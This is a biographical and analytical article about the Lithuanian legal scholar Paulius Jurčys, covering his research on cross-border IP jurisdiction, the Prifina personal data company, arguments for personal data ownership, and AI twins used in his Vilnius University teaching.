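# Paulius Jurčys: legal career, Prifina, and work on data ownership and AI

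## Legal training and career in Lithuania, Japan and the United States

Paulius Jurčys, who also publishes as Paul or Paulius Jurcys, is a Lithuanian lawyer and legal scholar best known for arguing that people should own the data about them and the AI replicas that can be built from it. He works on copyright, data privacy and AI, and co-founded the San Francisco personal-data company Prifina in 2018. Most of his papers have co-authors. In several, he defends a model of data ownership that Prifina sells, so he has a commercial stake in some of his scholarly arguments. His earlier research was on which country's courts should hear cross-border disputes over intellectual property (patents, trade marks, copyright and similar rights).

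### Vilnius and Kyushu

Jurčys received a master's in law from Vilnius University in 2006, according to his staff profile, Vilnius University Faculty of Law's *Jurčys Paulius, Senior lecturer Dr., LL.M*, which is also the source for the dates of his later degrees. In *Ambition Is Key* (2024), a Vilnius University interview, he traces his choice of field to his second year, when each student in a criminal law seminar was given a real case to review. He was given a murder case that included photographs. He enjoyed the theory of criminal law but decided the practice might be "too much", and his interest moved to the sources of creativity and so to intellectual property. He spent his fourth year in Germany on Erasmus, the European student exchange scheme, where he took 19 law courses in German and entered three moot courts, or mock trials. He studied there at the University of Münster, according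 to Kyushu University's *Paul Jurčys*.

He turned down offers from law firms and applied to universities in Singapore and Japan. Kyushu University, in Fukuoka, replied fastest and offered a scholarship and health insurance. He expected to spend a year there but stayed longer, earning an LL.M. (master of laws) in 2007 and a doctorate in 2010, and holding a postdoctoral fellowship from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science in 2010–2011. He began lecturing as a doctoral student.

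Jurčys told Vilnius University that he spent seven years in Japan, but *Paulius Jurcys*, a December 2014 note on the website of CopyrightX, a Harvard copyright course, gives "almost eight years". The second figure fits the other dates better, since he seems to have arrived in September 2006, and Cuniberti (2013), in a notice on the blog *Conflict of Laws*, still placed him at Kyushu in January 2013.

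### Why one dispute needs many courts

At Kyushu, Toshiyuki Kono, the law professor who coordinated the international programme, steered Jurčys towards private international law. National courts use this body of law to decide whether they may hear a case with foreign elements (jurisdiction), which country's law applies, and whether to enforce a judgment from abroad.

Intellectual property makes this harder because the rights are territorial. A Japanese patent is valid only in Japan, so a company that sells one product worldwide relies on a separate right in each country, and a dispute over the product can lead to a separate lawsuit in each. Jurčys (2012), in *International Jurisdiction in Intellectual Property Disputes*, uses the example of Apple and Samsung, which litigated in the United States, Australia, Japan, Korea and several European countries at once.

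In *Jurisdiction over Ubiquitous Copyright Infringements*, Kono and Jurcys (2015) trace the territorial limits of copyright to printing privileges, which a king granted and which had no force outside his kingdom. National statutes later replaced these privileges but kept the territorial limit. Courts in common law countries, such as Britain and the United States, were also reluctant to hear suits over foreign patents. They treated a patent as an act of state and compared these suits to disputes over foreign land, which only the courts of that country could decide. They then extended this reluctance to copyright. In the 1994 *Subafilms* case, about videocassettes of the Beatles film *Yellow Submarine*, a US appeals court limited damages to infringement inside the United States, although the cassettes had also sold abroad.

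In 2011 the UK Supreme Court weakened the barrier in Britain by holding that an English court could hear a claim for infringement of US copyright as long as it had jurisdiction over the defendant. The defendant, Andrew Ainsworth, lived in England, and George Lucas's side had sued him for selling Stormtrooper helmets made with the original *Star Wars* tools.

Civil law countries, which include most of continental Europe and Japan, have had less trouble with foreign copyright because copyright needs no registration. For registered rights such as patents, many of them let only the courts of the country of registration decide validity. In *GAT v LuK* (2006), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied that rule even when the defendant challenges the patent's validity only as a defence. Defendants can therefore easily break up a combined case by raising such a challenge.

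The internet made the problem worse, since a work posted online may infringe copyright in every country where people can open the page. In *eDate* (2011), the EU court allowed people whose personality rights were infringed online to claim for all the harm in the country where they have their "centre of interests". It refused to do the same for copyright in *Pinckney* (2013), where a French musician found that an Austrian company had pressed CDs of his songs, which British websites then sold. He could sue at home in Toulouse, but the French court could deal only with the infringement in France. To recover for all the harm in one court, he would have had to sue in Austria, where the company was based.

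### The comparative book and the home-court proposal

Jurčys told Vilnius University that three years of comparative research with Kono resulted in "a book of almost 1200 pages". He did not name the book, but the subject, date and length match *Intellectual Property and Private International Law* (2012), a 1,132-page volume edited by Kono. The volume grew out of a comparative law congress in Washington in July 2010. Kono and Jurčys wrote its General Report, which compares the legal systems, and specialists from 20 countries wrote the national chapters.

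Kono and Jurčys's General Report describes a two-part questionnaire. The first part asked each national reporter for the treaties, statutes and institutions that govern enforcement. The second used up to 12 hypothetical disputes instead of abstract questions, and asked how the courts of that country would deal with each. Kono and Jurčys borrowed this approach from projects drafting a European civil code. It helps with comparison because two countries with similar statutes may still send the same plaintiff to different courts. The topics include jurisdiction over the defendant, the joining of related claims, emergency orders, ownership of work that employees create, and the enforcement of foreign judgments.

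The General Report uses the answers to identify the main differences between legal systems and the weak points of cross-border enforcement, and it compares national law with several sets of model rules. Negotiations at the Hague Conference on Private International Law began in the 1990s but led only to a 2005 convention on agreements about which court will hear a dispute. Because governments had failed to agree on a broader treaty, groups of experts in the United States, Europe, Japan and Korea then wrote the model rules as non-binding principles. Jurčys co-wrote a summary of the discussion for *Intellectual Property in the Global Arena*, a volume from a May 2009 Tokyo conference that compared three of the proposals. In his own 2012 article, he found that the proposals differ even on basic matters, such as whether a defendant's "domicile" or "residence" counts, and that court practice lagged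 far behind all of them.

By 2015, he and Kono had proposed that a copyright holder should, in certain cases, be able to sue for infringement everywhere in a single court, in the country where the holder's economic interests are centred. Plaintiffs seldom sue in more than a few countries, and they often choose their own. A defendant can usually guess where a known author or publisher is based. A single case would also prevent parallel suits and might encourage the parties to settle. To limit the rule, they would look for a significant effect of the defendant's conduct on the holder's home market, and would let the court apply only the laws of the one or few countries whose markets suffered most.

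Kono and Jurcys take two objections seriously. The first is that copyright is partly economic policy, so a country may reasonably want its own courts to judge how far its rights extend. They grant that strict territoriality gives certainty, but doubt that certainty should outweigh efficiency. The second is that large publishers and record labels, which can already afford to litigate abroad, would gain a powerful advantage over small defendants. In response, they narrow the proposal: the relaxed rule should mainly serve freelance photographers, authors and performers, much as existing rules let consumers and employees sue at home, and the judge should weigh the economic power of both sides.

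That concession somewhat weakens their case for the home court, which they recommend partly because it is predictable. A defendant cannot easily predict whether a judge will find a given plaintiff weak enough to deserve the concession. The efficiency argument also relies on case law and general reasoning, and they give no figures for what separate suits cost or how many authors give up. It is strongest for someone like the musician in *Pinckney*, whose losses in any one country may be too small to justify a lawsuit there.

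In 2010, Jurčys joined an International Law Association committee working on the same subject. Over ten years, 35 scholars from 20 jurisdictions produced 35 model provisions, which the association approved on 13 December 2020, according to Kono, Metzger and de Miguel Asensio's introduction to the *Kyoto Guidelines*. The provisions are non-binding and meant for courts and legislators to draw on. Blom, Dreyfuss, Jurcys and colleagues (2021) wrote up the chapter on jurisdiction in *Kyoto Guidelines*. It keeps the defendant's domicile as the basic place to sue and adds alternatives for contract and infringement claims.

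### Harvard, Google and a Tokyo law firm

Jurčys told Vilnius University that he left Japan because his lectures suffered from his lack of practical experience. He applied to Harvard, Yale and Stanford and chose Harvard Law School, where he completed a second LL.M. in 2015. He took courses in intellectual property, innovation, and the law and finance of new ventures. He was struck by the constant debate in American teaching and its emphasis on economic analysis, which judges legal rules by their costs and benefits.

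After Harvard, Jurčys worked briefly at Google, though the interview gives neither dates nor a job title. He then spent a year at a law firm in Tokyo. The April 2016 version of CopyrightX's *Paulius Jurcys* places him at a "boutique" firm there, working mainly on cross-border deals involving major Japanese technology companies. He then moved to Silicon Valley to start a business, which he calls "totally unexpected" for someone who had imagined becoming a judge, an advocate or a prosecutor.

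### Teaching, fellowships and Vinted

His longest-running academic tie since then has been with Vilnius, where he is a senior lecturer in the law faculty. He teaches data privacy, comparative legal traditions and CopyrightX, a copyright course that the faculty runs jointly with Harvard Law School. The title "CopyrightX teaching fellow" refers to his teaching in the course's network of affiliates, not to a position on the Harvard faculty.

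LexLab, the law and technology centre at UC Law San Francisco, lists Jurčys as a research fellow on its undated page *Paul Jurcys, PhD*. He is also a visiting scholar at the UC Berkeley School of Law. Tech Policy Press lists this position on its undated page *Paul Jurcys*, and a signed note confirms that he held it in April 2026. A reported fellowship at CodeX, Stanford Law School's centre for legal informatics, is unconfirmed.

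That signed note is in Jurcys and Fenwick (2026). *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* proposes that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision, should negotiate the use of copyrighted works. Mark Fenwick is a professor at Kyushu, so Jurčys has kept a professional link to Japan since his move. The note also lists Jurčys as Senior IP Counsel, an in-house intellectual property role, at Vinted, the Lithuanian online marketplace for second-hand goods. He still held that post in August 2026, according to The National Law Review's *Paul Jurcys*, which adds that he is licensed to practise in California and Lithuania. Neither 2026 note mentions Prifina. The undated biographies describe him as a co-founder with a current role there, but they may be older.

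### The turn to personal data

Jurčys has explained how he came to intellectual property, but in the Vilnius interview he does not say why he turned to personal data. The two subjects overlap somewhat in his published work. His 2015 article with Kono already lists the protection of personal data among the legal problems of cloud computing, which stores people's files on remote servers. In a footnote, they suggest that "right holder" could cover anyone who originates information, including a doctor who saves a patient's details in a hospital database. On the view Jurčys later took, the patient would hold that right instead of the doctor.

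Personal data is information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, such as a name or a heart-rate record that someone can link to the person who wore the watch. EU data protection law calls that person the data subject. The data controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, such as a watch company. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. It requires controllers to have a legal basis for processing personal data. It also gives data subjects rights against controllers, including rights to see their data and, in some circumstances, to have it erased, but it does not declare them the owners of that data.

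Jurčys began publishing on data ownership in the summer of 2020, with two English articles in July and August and a Lithuanian commentary a few days later. Links in his Vilnius University Faculty of Law profile show that the English articles appeared on Prifina's Medium page, so his writing on ownership was closely linked to the company from the start. The three main publications in the profile deal with data, voice cloning and AI replicas, not jurisdiction. In *A New Social Contract. Reclaiming Ownership of Our Data*, Jurčys (2025) argues that people believe their personal data belongs to them but have little real influence over how companies such as Facebook, Amazon and OpenAI use it.

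## Prifina and the user-held data model

Jurčys and the technology entrepreneurs who started Prifina with him planned to give each user a private store for data from many services, and to let outside developers build apps that run inside it. He wrote some of his law articles defending this arrangement with Prifina colleagues. By 2026 the company was selling a narrower product, a chatbot that answers questions using documents its owner uploads.

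### The company

According to *The Short Version*, Prifina's account of its history, the idea predates the company. In 2004, Jouko Ahvenainen and Kimmo Kiviluoto ran a data analytics business together and began to imagine a system in which individuals control their own data. They applied for a patent on phone software that would learn about its user and filter messages, but social network analysis soon took up all their time. Six months before the iPhone's launch, a venture capitalist told them that people would never install apps on their phones. Ahvenainen later founded several financial technology companies with Valto Loikkanen and Markus Lampinen. At the end of 2017, he and Loikkanen returned to the idea and built test systems with Tero Ahola and other developers.

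Jurčys met Ahvenainen at a blockchain conference in San Francisco in June 2018 and joined as the expert on privacy and regulation. He had worked at Google on the "right to be forgotten", which lets people in the EU ask search engines to remove certain results about them. Lampinen joined as chief executive that December. In an undated profile for the Copyright Society, Jurčys gives his title at Prifina as chief privacy, data and AI officer. The startup directory Gust dates the company's founding to January 2019, not 2018, possibly because it was incorporated then.

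Prifina's first app combined readings from Fitbit trackers and Oura smart rings with other health data, and showed users how their habits related to their wellbeing. The app also served as a demonstration for outside developers. The *About Us* page in Prifina's developer documentation describes an open-source platform whose apps need no servers of their own and keep no logs.

There are no public figures for Prifina's active users, paying customers or revenue. The investor database VCBacked lists total funding of $500,000, with the latest round in July 2025, and names the startup accelerator Startup Wise Guys as an investor. Gust's undated listing gives ten employees. Prifina claimed a community of more than 20,000 developers in 2021, while its 2024 sign-up page, *Apply for Early Access*, mentions "over 10,000 people". Neither number measures use, since people can join a mailing list without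 connecting any data.

### How the model works

Jurčys and his co-authors call their arrangement the user-held data model, or the "human-centric" model in later papers. A hypothetical user, Rasa, wears a smartwatch, lets Google Maps record where she goes, and shops on Amazon. The watch maker holds her heart rate data, Google holds her location history, and Amazon holds her purchase records, so she cannot easily see all three together.

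*The Future of International Data Transfers* (Jurcys, Corrales Compagnucci and Fenwick, 2022) describes how a user could collect her data in a personal data cloud, a private store that the paper compares to a Dropbox folder. She first picks her devices and accounts from a dashboard. The software then fetches her data in the background through each company's API (application programming interface), a channel through which programs exchange data. Fitbit and Oura already offer APIs.

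This step copies the data, which gives Rasa a store that she controls. Google and Amazon still keep their own records and can continue to use them under their own terms.

Next, software inside the cloud converts all the data into one format. Her watch might record a pulse every few seconds, while a shopping record has only the date of an order. An app can compare the two only after the software has matched them up.

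The combined data is then private by default, so only Rasa can see it until she chooses to share it. Apps run where the data is stored, so the data doesn't have to be sent to them. A developer might write one that checks whether Rasa sleeps worse after late journeys home or in weeks when she orders more coffee. Once she installs it, the app does the calculation in her cloud and shows the answer on her screen. The developer doesn't receive her heart rate, routes, purchases or the answer.

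If Rasa explicitly consents, the developer might also see an anonymised "profile card" with her age group, income level or habits. She could limit that access to a certain period, purpose or recipient.

According to Jurcys and colleagues, developers would also benefit because they would not need to run servers full of personal data and could use combinations of data that no single device maker has. The maker of a glucose sensor, for example, normally sees only glucose readings. However, Rasa's protection depends on the platform preventing apps from sending her data out.

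### Licences for personal data

For companies that want the data itself, *My Data, My Terms* (Jurcys, Donewald and colleagues, 2020) proposed a set of standard licences. Two of the paper's four authors, Jurčys and Lampinen, worked at Prifina.

The user sets the terms before a company gets access to their data. They first choose how anonymous to remain, then decide separately whether the company may track them, store their profile, combine it with other people's, share it, or sell it. Each licence can also set how long access lasts, identify who is viewing the data, and state what the user gets in return, such as a discount. For example, Rasa could let a sports shop see her age range and weekly running distance for one hour, forbid it to store or sell this data, and get money off a pair of shoes in return. She could later change the terms without contacting the shop.

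Jurčys and his colleagues expect common combinations to become default licences in each industry. They compare the scheme to Creative Commons, which gives authors ready-made terms for sharing their work. But a Creative Commons licence relies on copyright, so anyone who breaks its terms may infringe a right that the author already holds. Jurčys and his colleagues reject an equivalent right in personal data. They argue that nobody has given a sound justification for one, that several parties often contribute to the same data, and that co-owners could block each other from using it. They also fear that a large platform would demand a free licence as a condition of using its service.

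A personal data licence would therefore have to bind a company through contract and data protection law. Under the GDPR, a company that relies on consent can process data only in the ways the person has consented to. Some legal duties would still override the licence. For example, a bank must keep certain records to prevent money laundering, whatever its customer prefers.

Rasa can cut off the shop's access to her cloud at once. But if the shop has already copied her profile against her terms, she has to discover the breach and then complain or sue, and the proposal includes no audits or penalties. The authors' worry about bargaining power also applies to their own licences, because a platform could turn away anyone whose licence forbids tracking. A year later, in *Ownership of User-Held Data*, Jurcys, Donewald and colleagues took the opposite position on property, arguing that people should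 own the data in their personal clouds.

### Avoiding international transfers

The 2022 paper applies the model to transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), which were a problem for many businesses at the time. The GDPR allows these transfers only under certain conditions. The simplest is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that the destination protects data as well as EU law does. Without one, companies often use standard contractual clauses, template terms that commit the recipient to EU-level protection.

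The Austrian campaigner Max Schrems twice persuaded the Court of Justice of the European Union to strike down special arrangements for the United States, in 2015 and July 2020. He objected to American authorities' access to data held by companies such as Facebook. More than 5,300 companies had relied on the second arrangement. The court upheld the standard clauses, but exporters now had to check case by case whether the destination's law undermined them and, if it did, add further safeguards, which the court did not specify.

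Jurčys and colleagues propose avoiding the transfer altogether. In their example, Tom connects his Apple Watch, Oura ring and Fitbit scales to his personal data cloud. An app called BetterSleep runs inside the cloud and compares his sleep with his steps and exercise, but its publisher sees none of his data. In their view, there is no data exporter or importer, so there is no transfer to assess.

In their second case, Tom is a nurse whose hospital has a legal duty to check the health of its staff. An app called HealthyMind reads his temperature, heart rate and rest, then sends his managers a green, yellow or red icon. The authors argue that this also removes the need for a transfer, because the app produces the report inside Tom's cloud. The argument is less convincing here, because a red icon linked to Tom is still information about an identifiable person's health, and it has left his cloud.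 If the hospital kept its reports on a server outside Europe, the transfer rules could apply. Tom may also find it hard to refuse an app that his employer uses to meet a legal duty.

The authors describe two versions that are more private. In one, only Tom sees the result. In the other, the hospital learns that one unnamed staff member had an unusual reading, although colleagues on a small ward might guess who it was.

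The authors accept that server location could still matter, and reply that users can choose both the provider and the country. But they name Amazon and Google Drive as possible hosts. Since Schrems was worried about data held by American companies, an Amazon server in Frankfurt would not clearly solve the problem.

Businesses also have less need for this solution than they did in 2022. The Commission adopted a new adequacy decision for the United States in July 2023, so companies can send data to certified American recipients without the extra checks.

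### Are EU portability rights too weak?

Rasa's cloud is useful only if she can get her data out of the services that hold it. EU law gives her a right to data portability, which lets her obtain her data from one service and move it elsewhere. *Data Portability Revisited* (Fenwick, Fertik et al., 2025) argues that this right still mainly serves companies. Jurčys is the third of its four authors.

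The GDPR's portability right covers data a person has "provided" to a company under consent or a contract. The company must send that data directly to another company only where this is technically feasible, and it has no general duty to keep its systems compatible with those of other companies. People who ask for their data often get a JSON file, a structured text format that programmers can use but most customers find hard to understand.

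Two newer laws are stronger. The Data Act gives users free access to data from connected devices such as Rasa's watch, continuously and in real time where feasible. The Digital Markets Act requires "gatekeepers", very large platforms that include Google and Amazon, to offer continuous, real-time access. Gatekeepers that violate the act can be fined up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover.

Fenwick and colleagues still find the rules fragmented. The laws define portability differently and cover different data, and they leave technical standards largely unregulated. The user has to make requests by hand, service by service. The authors compare three ways to organise the data instead:

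| System | Where the data is | Who can see it at the start | How it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent and opt-out, as in the GDPR and California's privacy law | On each company's servers | The company | The user asks for a copy or a transfer |
| Enterprise-centric, such as Gaia-X and Inrupt's pods | In linked company systems, or in a store that an organisation gives each customer | Organisations, under shared rules or with the customer's consent | Organisations exchange it through common standards |
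| Human-centric, such as Prifina's model | In the user's personal data cloud | Only the user | Apps come to the data |

Their case against the consent system is partly mathematical. If every service may exchange data with every other, *n* services need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections. The 80 services they suggest a typical consumer might use would need 3,160 connections, but only 80 with a personal cloud in the middle. They argue that each extra connection raises the risk of a breach. Rasa has no reason to send her pulse data to a film-streaming site, though, and nobody needs to move data between every pair of services, so the comparison somewhat overstates the problem.

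The enterprise-centric systems come closer to what the authors want. Gaia-X, which the German and French governments launched, sets common rules for sharing data among roughly 300 member organisations. Inrupt, the company of web inventor Tim Berners-Lee, supplies "pods", personal stores that keep data separate from apps. The BBC tested pods by letting selected users combine their BBC history with data from services such as Spotify, and used the results to personalise what it offered them. The Flemish government planned to give every citizen a pod from birth, which they could use to report a change of address or share their work history with an employer.

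Fenwick and colleagues object that people will end up with several pods from different organisations, each with another copy of their data. They also call pods "accessible by default", but their evidence for this is weak. According to the article they cite on Inrupt's technology, users can revoke most access, but some organisations must keep it for legal reasons. *My Data, My Terms* makes the same exception for banks and tax authorities. The two designs seem closer than Fenwick and colleagues suggest, and the main difference is whether an organisation or the individual sets up the store.

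The article covers the law only up to September 2024. The European Health Data Space, then a proposal, entered into force on 26 March 2025 and applies in stages. It gives patients free, immediate access to their electronic health records and lets them move those records between healthcare providers. The Data Act began to apply in September 2025. Laws that provide for continuous access now cover Rasa's watch, maps and shopping data, which weakens part of the article's criticism.

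They want the law to go further and treat portability as a fundamental right, because they see personal data as part of a person's identity. That would raise portability's legal status, but it would not put the data from Rasa's watch and her shopping account into a common format. Detailed technical standards would probably help her more.

### The record of personal data stores

Fenwick and colleagues concede that large technology companies gain almost nothing financially from making their systems work with others. In California, some companies demanded such strict proof of identity that agents struggled to make requests on their users' behalf. *My Data, My Terms* notes that Twitter and LinkedIn had restricted access for outside analytics companies, but argues that businesses will come to users voluntarily because people can supply fresher and more accurate data than brokers can. This is plausible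 for a small shop that knows little about Rasa, but less so for Amazon, which already has a record of her purchases there.

There is also little sign that many people want such a store. Fenwick and colleagues discuss only two pod case studies, the BBC and Flemish projects, and give no user numbers for either. They acknowledge that portability is not a priority for consumers, and infer that people want full control of their data instead. But most people may not want to manage their data. Fenwick and colleagues argue that people who worry about privacy still give data away because they lack practical tools. Figures on how many people keep using such a tool would help to test that explanation, but Prifina has not published any.

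The 2022 paper argues that hackers have less incentive to attack many separate clouds than one large database. This would help if each cloud had its own defences, but if one company runs them all on the same software, a single flaw could expose everyone. Rasa's cloud would also be a better target than any of her separate accounts, since it would show when she is away from home, her heart health and what she buys. Small operators carry risks too. *Personal Data Gentrification* (2021) cites a small private company in Finland that leaked people's mental health data. Jurcys and colleagues admitted in 2020 that nobody had yet found a way for people to take back their data in two or three clicks without weakening security.

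Users also depend on whoever runs the store, and Prifina has changed its product several times. *With Pri-AI, you can ask anything*, Prifina's page for an earlier test version, promised a "personal AI cloud computer" that only the user could access. The company then moved to AI twins, which are built from one person's data to simulate that person. *Prepare to Meet Your AI Twin*, its Kickstarter announcement, promised that all learning and processing would happen locally.

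In Prifina's current product, the owner of an AI twin adds knowledge by uploading files, importing a website, forwarding emails or dictating notes, according to the company's *AI Twin Owners Guide*. When a visitor asks the twin a question, the software finds relevant passages and sends them to a language model, which writes the reply. Prifina says that the files do not train the model and that only approved visitors can see private passages. It also says on its website that owners can choose where the processing happens, and it now aims the twin at speakers, authors, executives and teachers.

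Owners need a paid subscription to keep a twin online after the trial period. Prifina's *Legal and Privacy* says users own what they upload and can export or delete it. This lets them keep their documents if the company closes or changes course again, but a user who left would need another service to run the twin.

An undated Prifina marketing page, *Your Personal AI Twin, Powered by Your Data*, still lists wearables among the twin's data sources. The owner's guide has no instructions for connecting a watch, a location history or a shopping account, so Rasa could not use the twin to find out why she sleeps badly.

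## Ownership of personal data and AI twins

Jurčys argues that people should own their AI twins because they should own the data that goes into them. He and his co-authors argued for data ownership in 2021, then extended the argument to AI twins in an article they revised several times between 2024 and 2026. Many legal scholars reject data ownership, and even someone who accepts it could deny that owning the data means owning the twin.

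### From data to likenesses

The idea that people should own information about themselves is much older than Prifina. *Privacy as Property?*, by the privacy scholar Daniel Solove, quotes Alan Westin, an influential American writer on privacy in the 1960s, who wrote that personal information "should be defined as a property right". *A vision for global privacy bridges* (Spiekermann and Novotny, 2015) proposes a market in which customers would still own their personal information after giving it to a shop. An electronic policy attached to each piece of information would limit what the shop could do with it.

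In *Ownership of User-Held Data* (2021), Jurčys and five co-authors applied the idea to the personal data cloud. They argued that the data in it counts as an asset in property law because it is specifically defined, has economic value to the person and "can be freely alienated", meaning sold or given away. They also considered property superior to the rights the GDPR gives people against companies. This reversed the position of the 2020 licences paper. Jure Globocnik, who co-wrote the 2020 paper but not the 2021 article, had also co-written a 2017 statement by the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition that called for robust justification before any new property right in data was created.

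Jurčys also wrote about imitations of people. In 2020, he published an article with Meskys, Liaudanskas and Kalpokiene on regulating deepfakes, which are AI-made video or audio that falsely shows someone doing or saying something. A 2024 paper on voice cloning, with Brian Earp, Mark Fenwick and others, linked this subject to data ownership, since a voice recording is personal data and can also be used to make an imitation. Fifteen to twenty seconds of speech is enough for a convincing copy, according to the later twin article, which cites the voice paper.

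*Who Owns My AI Twin?* began as a four-author paper on "hybrid identities". Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues (2026) posted a revised version with six authors in January, and *Computer Law & Security Review* published the journal version, with seven authors, in June (Jurcys, Fenwick and colleagues, 2026). Valto Loikkanen, who helped start Prifina, is an author of all three versions.

### What an AI twin is

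Jurcys and colleagues define an AI twin as a digital representation of one person, built from personal data, that simulates their knowledge, behaviour and interactions. It may copy the person's face, voice or expertise. Their examples include DigiDan, a language model trained on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and a twin of the Lithuanian diplomat Vygaudas Ušackas. An AI agent, by contrast, carries out tasks such as booking a concert ticket and does not represent a particular person.

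They describe four stages of "AI twinning". Imitation copies surface features, so an imitation of Rasa might read out a message in her voice. Simulation models how she reasons and might answer a question she has never discussed. Emulation acts for her, for example by replying to emails or negotiating an agreement. Replication, which they call aspirational and ethically fraught, tries to continue her identity, values and experience, perhaps after her death.

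A twin can move from one stage to another as it receives more data and more freedom to act, so the authors want its legal treatment to change too. This makes their distinction between twins and agents less clear. A twin that negotiates for Rasa is doing an agent's work, and the main difference from other agents is that people may take its decisions as hers.

The evidence that twins can simulate people is mixed. Jurčys and colleagues cite an experiment by Park and colleagues, who built twins of 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. The twins reproduced participants' answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants did when they answered again. If participants repeated 80 percent of their own answers, for example, their twins would match 68 percent.

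Later results are weaker. *Who are you?* (2026) cites 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, who built twins from more than 500 survey answers per person. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between the twins' responses and those of the people they copied was only 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match. The twins did only modestly better than a language model with no data about the person. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) compared twins' judgments with their owners' ratings of real calls and found that making a twin sound like its owner lowered its accuracy.

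### Paul AI at Vilnius

Jurčys's own twin, Paul AI, illustrates the paper's four steps from data to output. The first step is to find data sources, which for Paul AI were his academic publications, slides, other teaching materials and information about his career. The second is to select what the twin should use, which for Paul AI was material on intellectual property, copyright, data protection and innovation. In the third, software stores and processes the selected data. In the fourth, a user asks a question and the twin answers.

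A large language model writes the Vilnius twins' answers, as in Prifina's current product. Such a model must first learn from far more text than one academic can write, although Young (2024), in *When the Teaching Assistant Is an AI ‘Twin’ of the Professor*, described the twins as "trained only on" their owners' materials.

In spring 2024, Jurčys used Paul AI in a data protection course he taught at Vilnius University with Goda Strikaitė-Latušinskaja, then a doctoral student. Her twin, Goda AI, covered law enforcement, court proceedings and the use of AI in the public sector. The lecturers told students to ask the twins first when they had questions.

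According to Vilnius University's *Education in the Age of AI* (2024), the first four lectures presented the human-centric approach to data on which Prifina bases its products. Students then worked in groups on data problems of their choice, and some produced business plans, phone apps or draft legislation. They could use ChatGPT, Claude and other AI tools, including in the exam.

The university's accounts of the results are favourable but contain no figures. The lecturers sent students a questionnaire at the end of the course, and a second Vilnius University article, *Education in the Age of AI*, summarises the answers. Students liked being able to clear up a point during a lecture without interrupting. Most also found it useful to see the tools' limits, such as giving different answers to the same open-ended question.

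One student, María Ignacia Borgoño Serrano, worried less about missing something because she could check with the AI twins later. She also wanted to ask longer questions than the four-line limit allowed, according to Vilnius University's *Artificial intelligence Is Changing the Way We Study* (2024). The law faculty later reported in the university's *VU Faculty of Law Lecturers’ AI Project Nominated for “AI Lithuania” Innovation* that the twins had "significantly reduced" stress and brought students closer to their lecturers.

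Neither the faculty nor the lecturers have published exam results for a comparison group or a measure of how often the twins answered correctly. Students also used general chatbots, so their comments cannot show what the twins added. Jurčys discussed feedback from before, during and after the course in a 2025 talk, *Paul Jurcys (Law)*, but the talk's summary includes no numbers.

Marc Watkins, who teaches writing at the University of Mississippi, objected to the basic idea of such bots, telling Young that they hand the relationship between teachers and students to an algorithm. Young also reported that the twins were sometimes a distraction in class, and that Jurčys admitted Paul AI puts things a bit differently than he would. That difference matters for the claim that a twin extends its owner, because a student could repeat one of Paul AI's answers as Jurčys's opinion.

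### Can a person own their data?

Jurčys and colleagues borrow a metaphor from the anime *Ghost in the Shell*. The "ghost" is a person's data, and the "shell" is the infrastructure that stores and runs it. They argue that current law protects the shell better than the ghost. To correct this, they apply three conditions for property, which they trace to Roman law: a clearly defined asset, exclusive control, and value to the individual.

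The authors say that data in a personal data cloud has a clear boundary, unlike data in general. Rasa would own only what her cloud contained at a given time. They use this boundary to answer critics such as Lothar Determann, who wrote the 2019 article *No One Owns Data*. In the authors' view, earlier critics discussed data too abstractly because most of it was then on company platforms.

A boundary doesn't solve the problem of copying, though. If a thief takes Rasa's bicycle, she can no longer ride it, but if Google copies her location history, she still has it. In *Libertarian Answer Man*, Kinsella (2026) argues that people can own only scarce resources, which are those they can come into conflict over. Grimmelmann and Mulligan (2023), by contrast, would apply ordinary personal property law to copies of data, but they distinguish this from property in personal information. Under their approach,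 Rasa might have a claim if someone destroyed her copy, but probably not if Google used its own.

Jurčys and colleagues limit ownership to the copies of data in a person's own cloud. This avoids claiming that people own every copy, but it also gives up much of what they want ownership to achieve. In *A New Social Contract*, Jurčys complains that Mitsubishi collects data from people's cars and that LinkedIn used members' posts to improve its AI. If Rasa owned only the copies in her cloud, both companies could continue these practices.

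To show exclusive control, the authors rely on passwords and on the uniqueness of the collection, since only Rasa has the full combination of data in her cloud. This shows that she controls access to her cloud, but she does not exclusively control most of the facts in it. Marinotti (2022) also notes in *Possessing Intangibles* that lawyers generally consider possession inapplicable to intangible assets.

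American courts use a similar three-part test, which the New York Law Journal's *You Are the Product But Do You Own the Data* (2025) discusses. In *Kremen v. Cohen*, a dispute over an internet domain name, a federal appeals court asked whether the interest was precisely defined, whether someone could control it exclusively, and whether the owner had a legitimate claim to exclude others. Jurcys and colleagues use value as the third part instead. But people can value something without having the right to exclude others from it, so their test leaves out the most disputed question. In two 2012 cases, against LinkedIn and Apple, a federal court in California found no property interest in personal data.

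Much personal data also concerns more than one person. In *Modernizing Data Control*, Banerjee, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out that a phone record identifies both the caller and the person called. They ask whether one person should be allowed to sell data when its use affects others. Jurčys and Globocnik had also raised the problem of co-owners in the licences paper. It is a particular problem for knowledge twins, which may draw on emails. If Rasa uploads her correspondence, her twin may reveal the secrets of a friend who never agreed to this. The 2026 twin article does not say who would own such messages.

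Jurčys's evidence that personal data is valuable comes from a study by Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein. Participants would pay only $5 a month to protect their data, but wanted $80 a month to give up access to it. Jurčys emphasises the $80 figure and says the 16-to-1 ratio shows that people value data more than clean water or air. But the ratio compares two prices for the same thing, so it doesn't measure how much people value data relative to water or air. The $5 figure could equally suggest that many people would not spend much to protect their data. Banerjee and colleagues add that one person's data is worth little on its own, since companies profit mainly from combining many people's data.

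The authors also appeal to a widely held intuition that personal data belongs to the person it describes. The AI companion users interviewed for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) did not all apply this intuition in the same way. One claimed a right to everything they had told their companion, but some described their conversations as jointly owned.

### The paradox of single ownership

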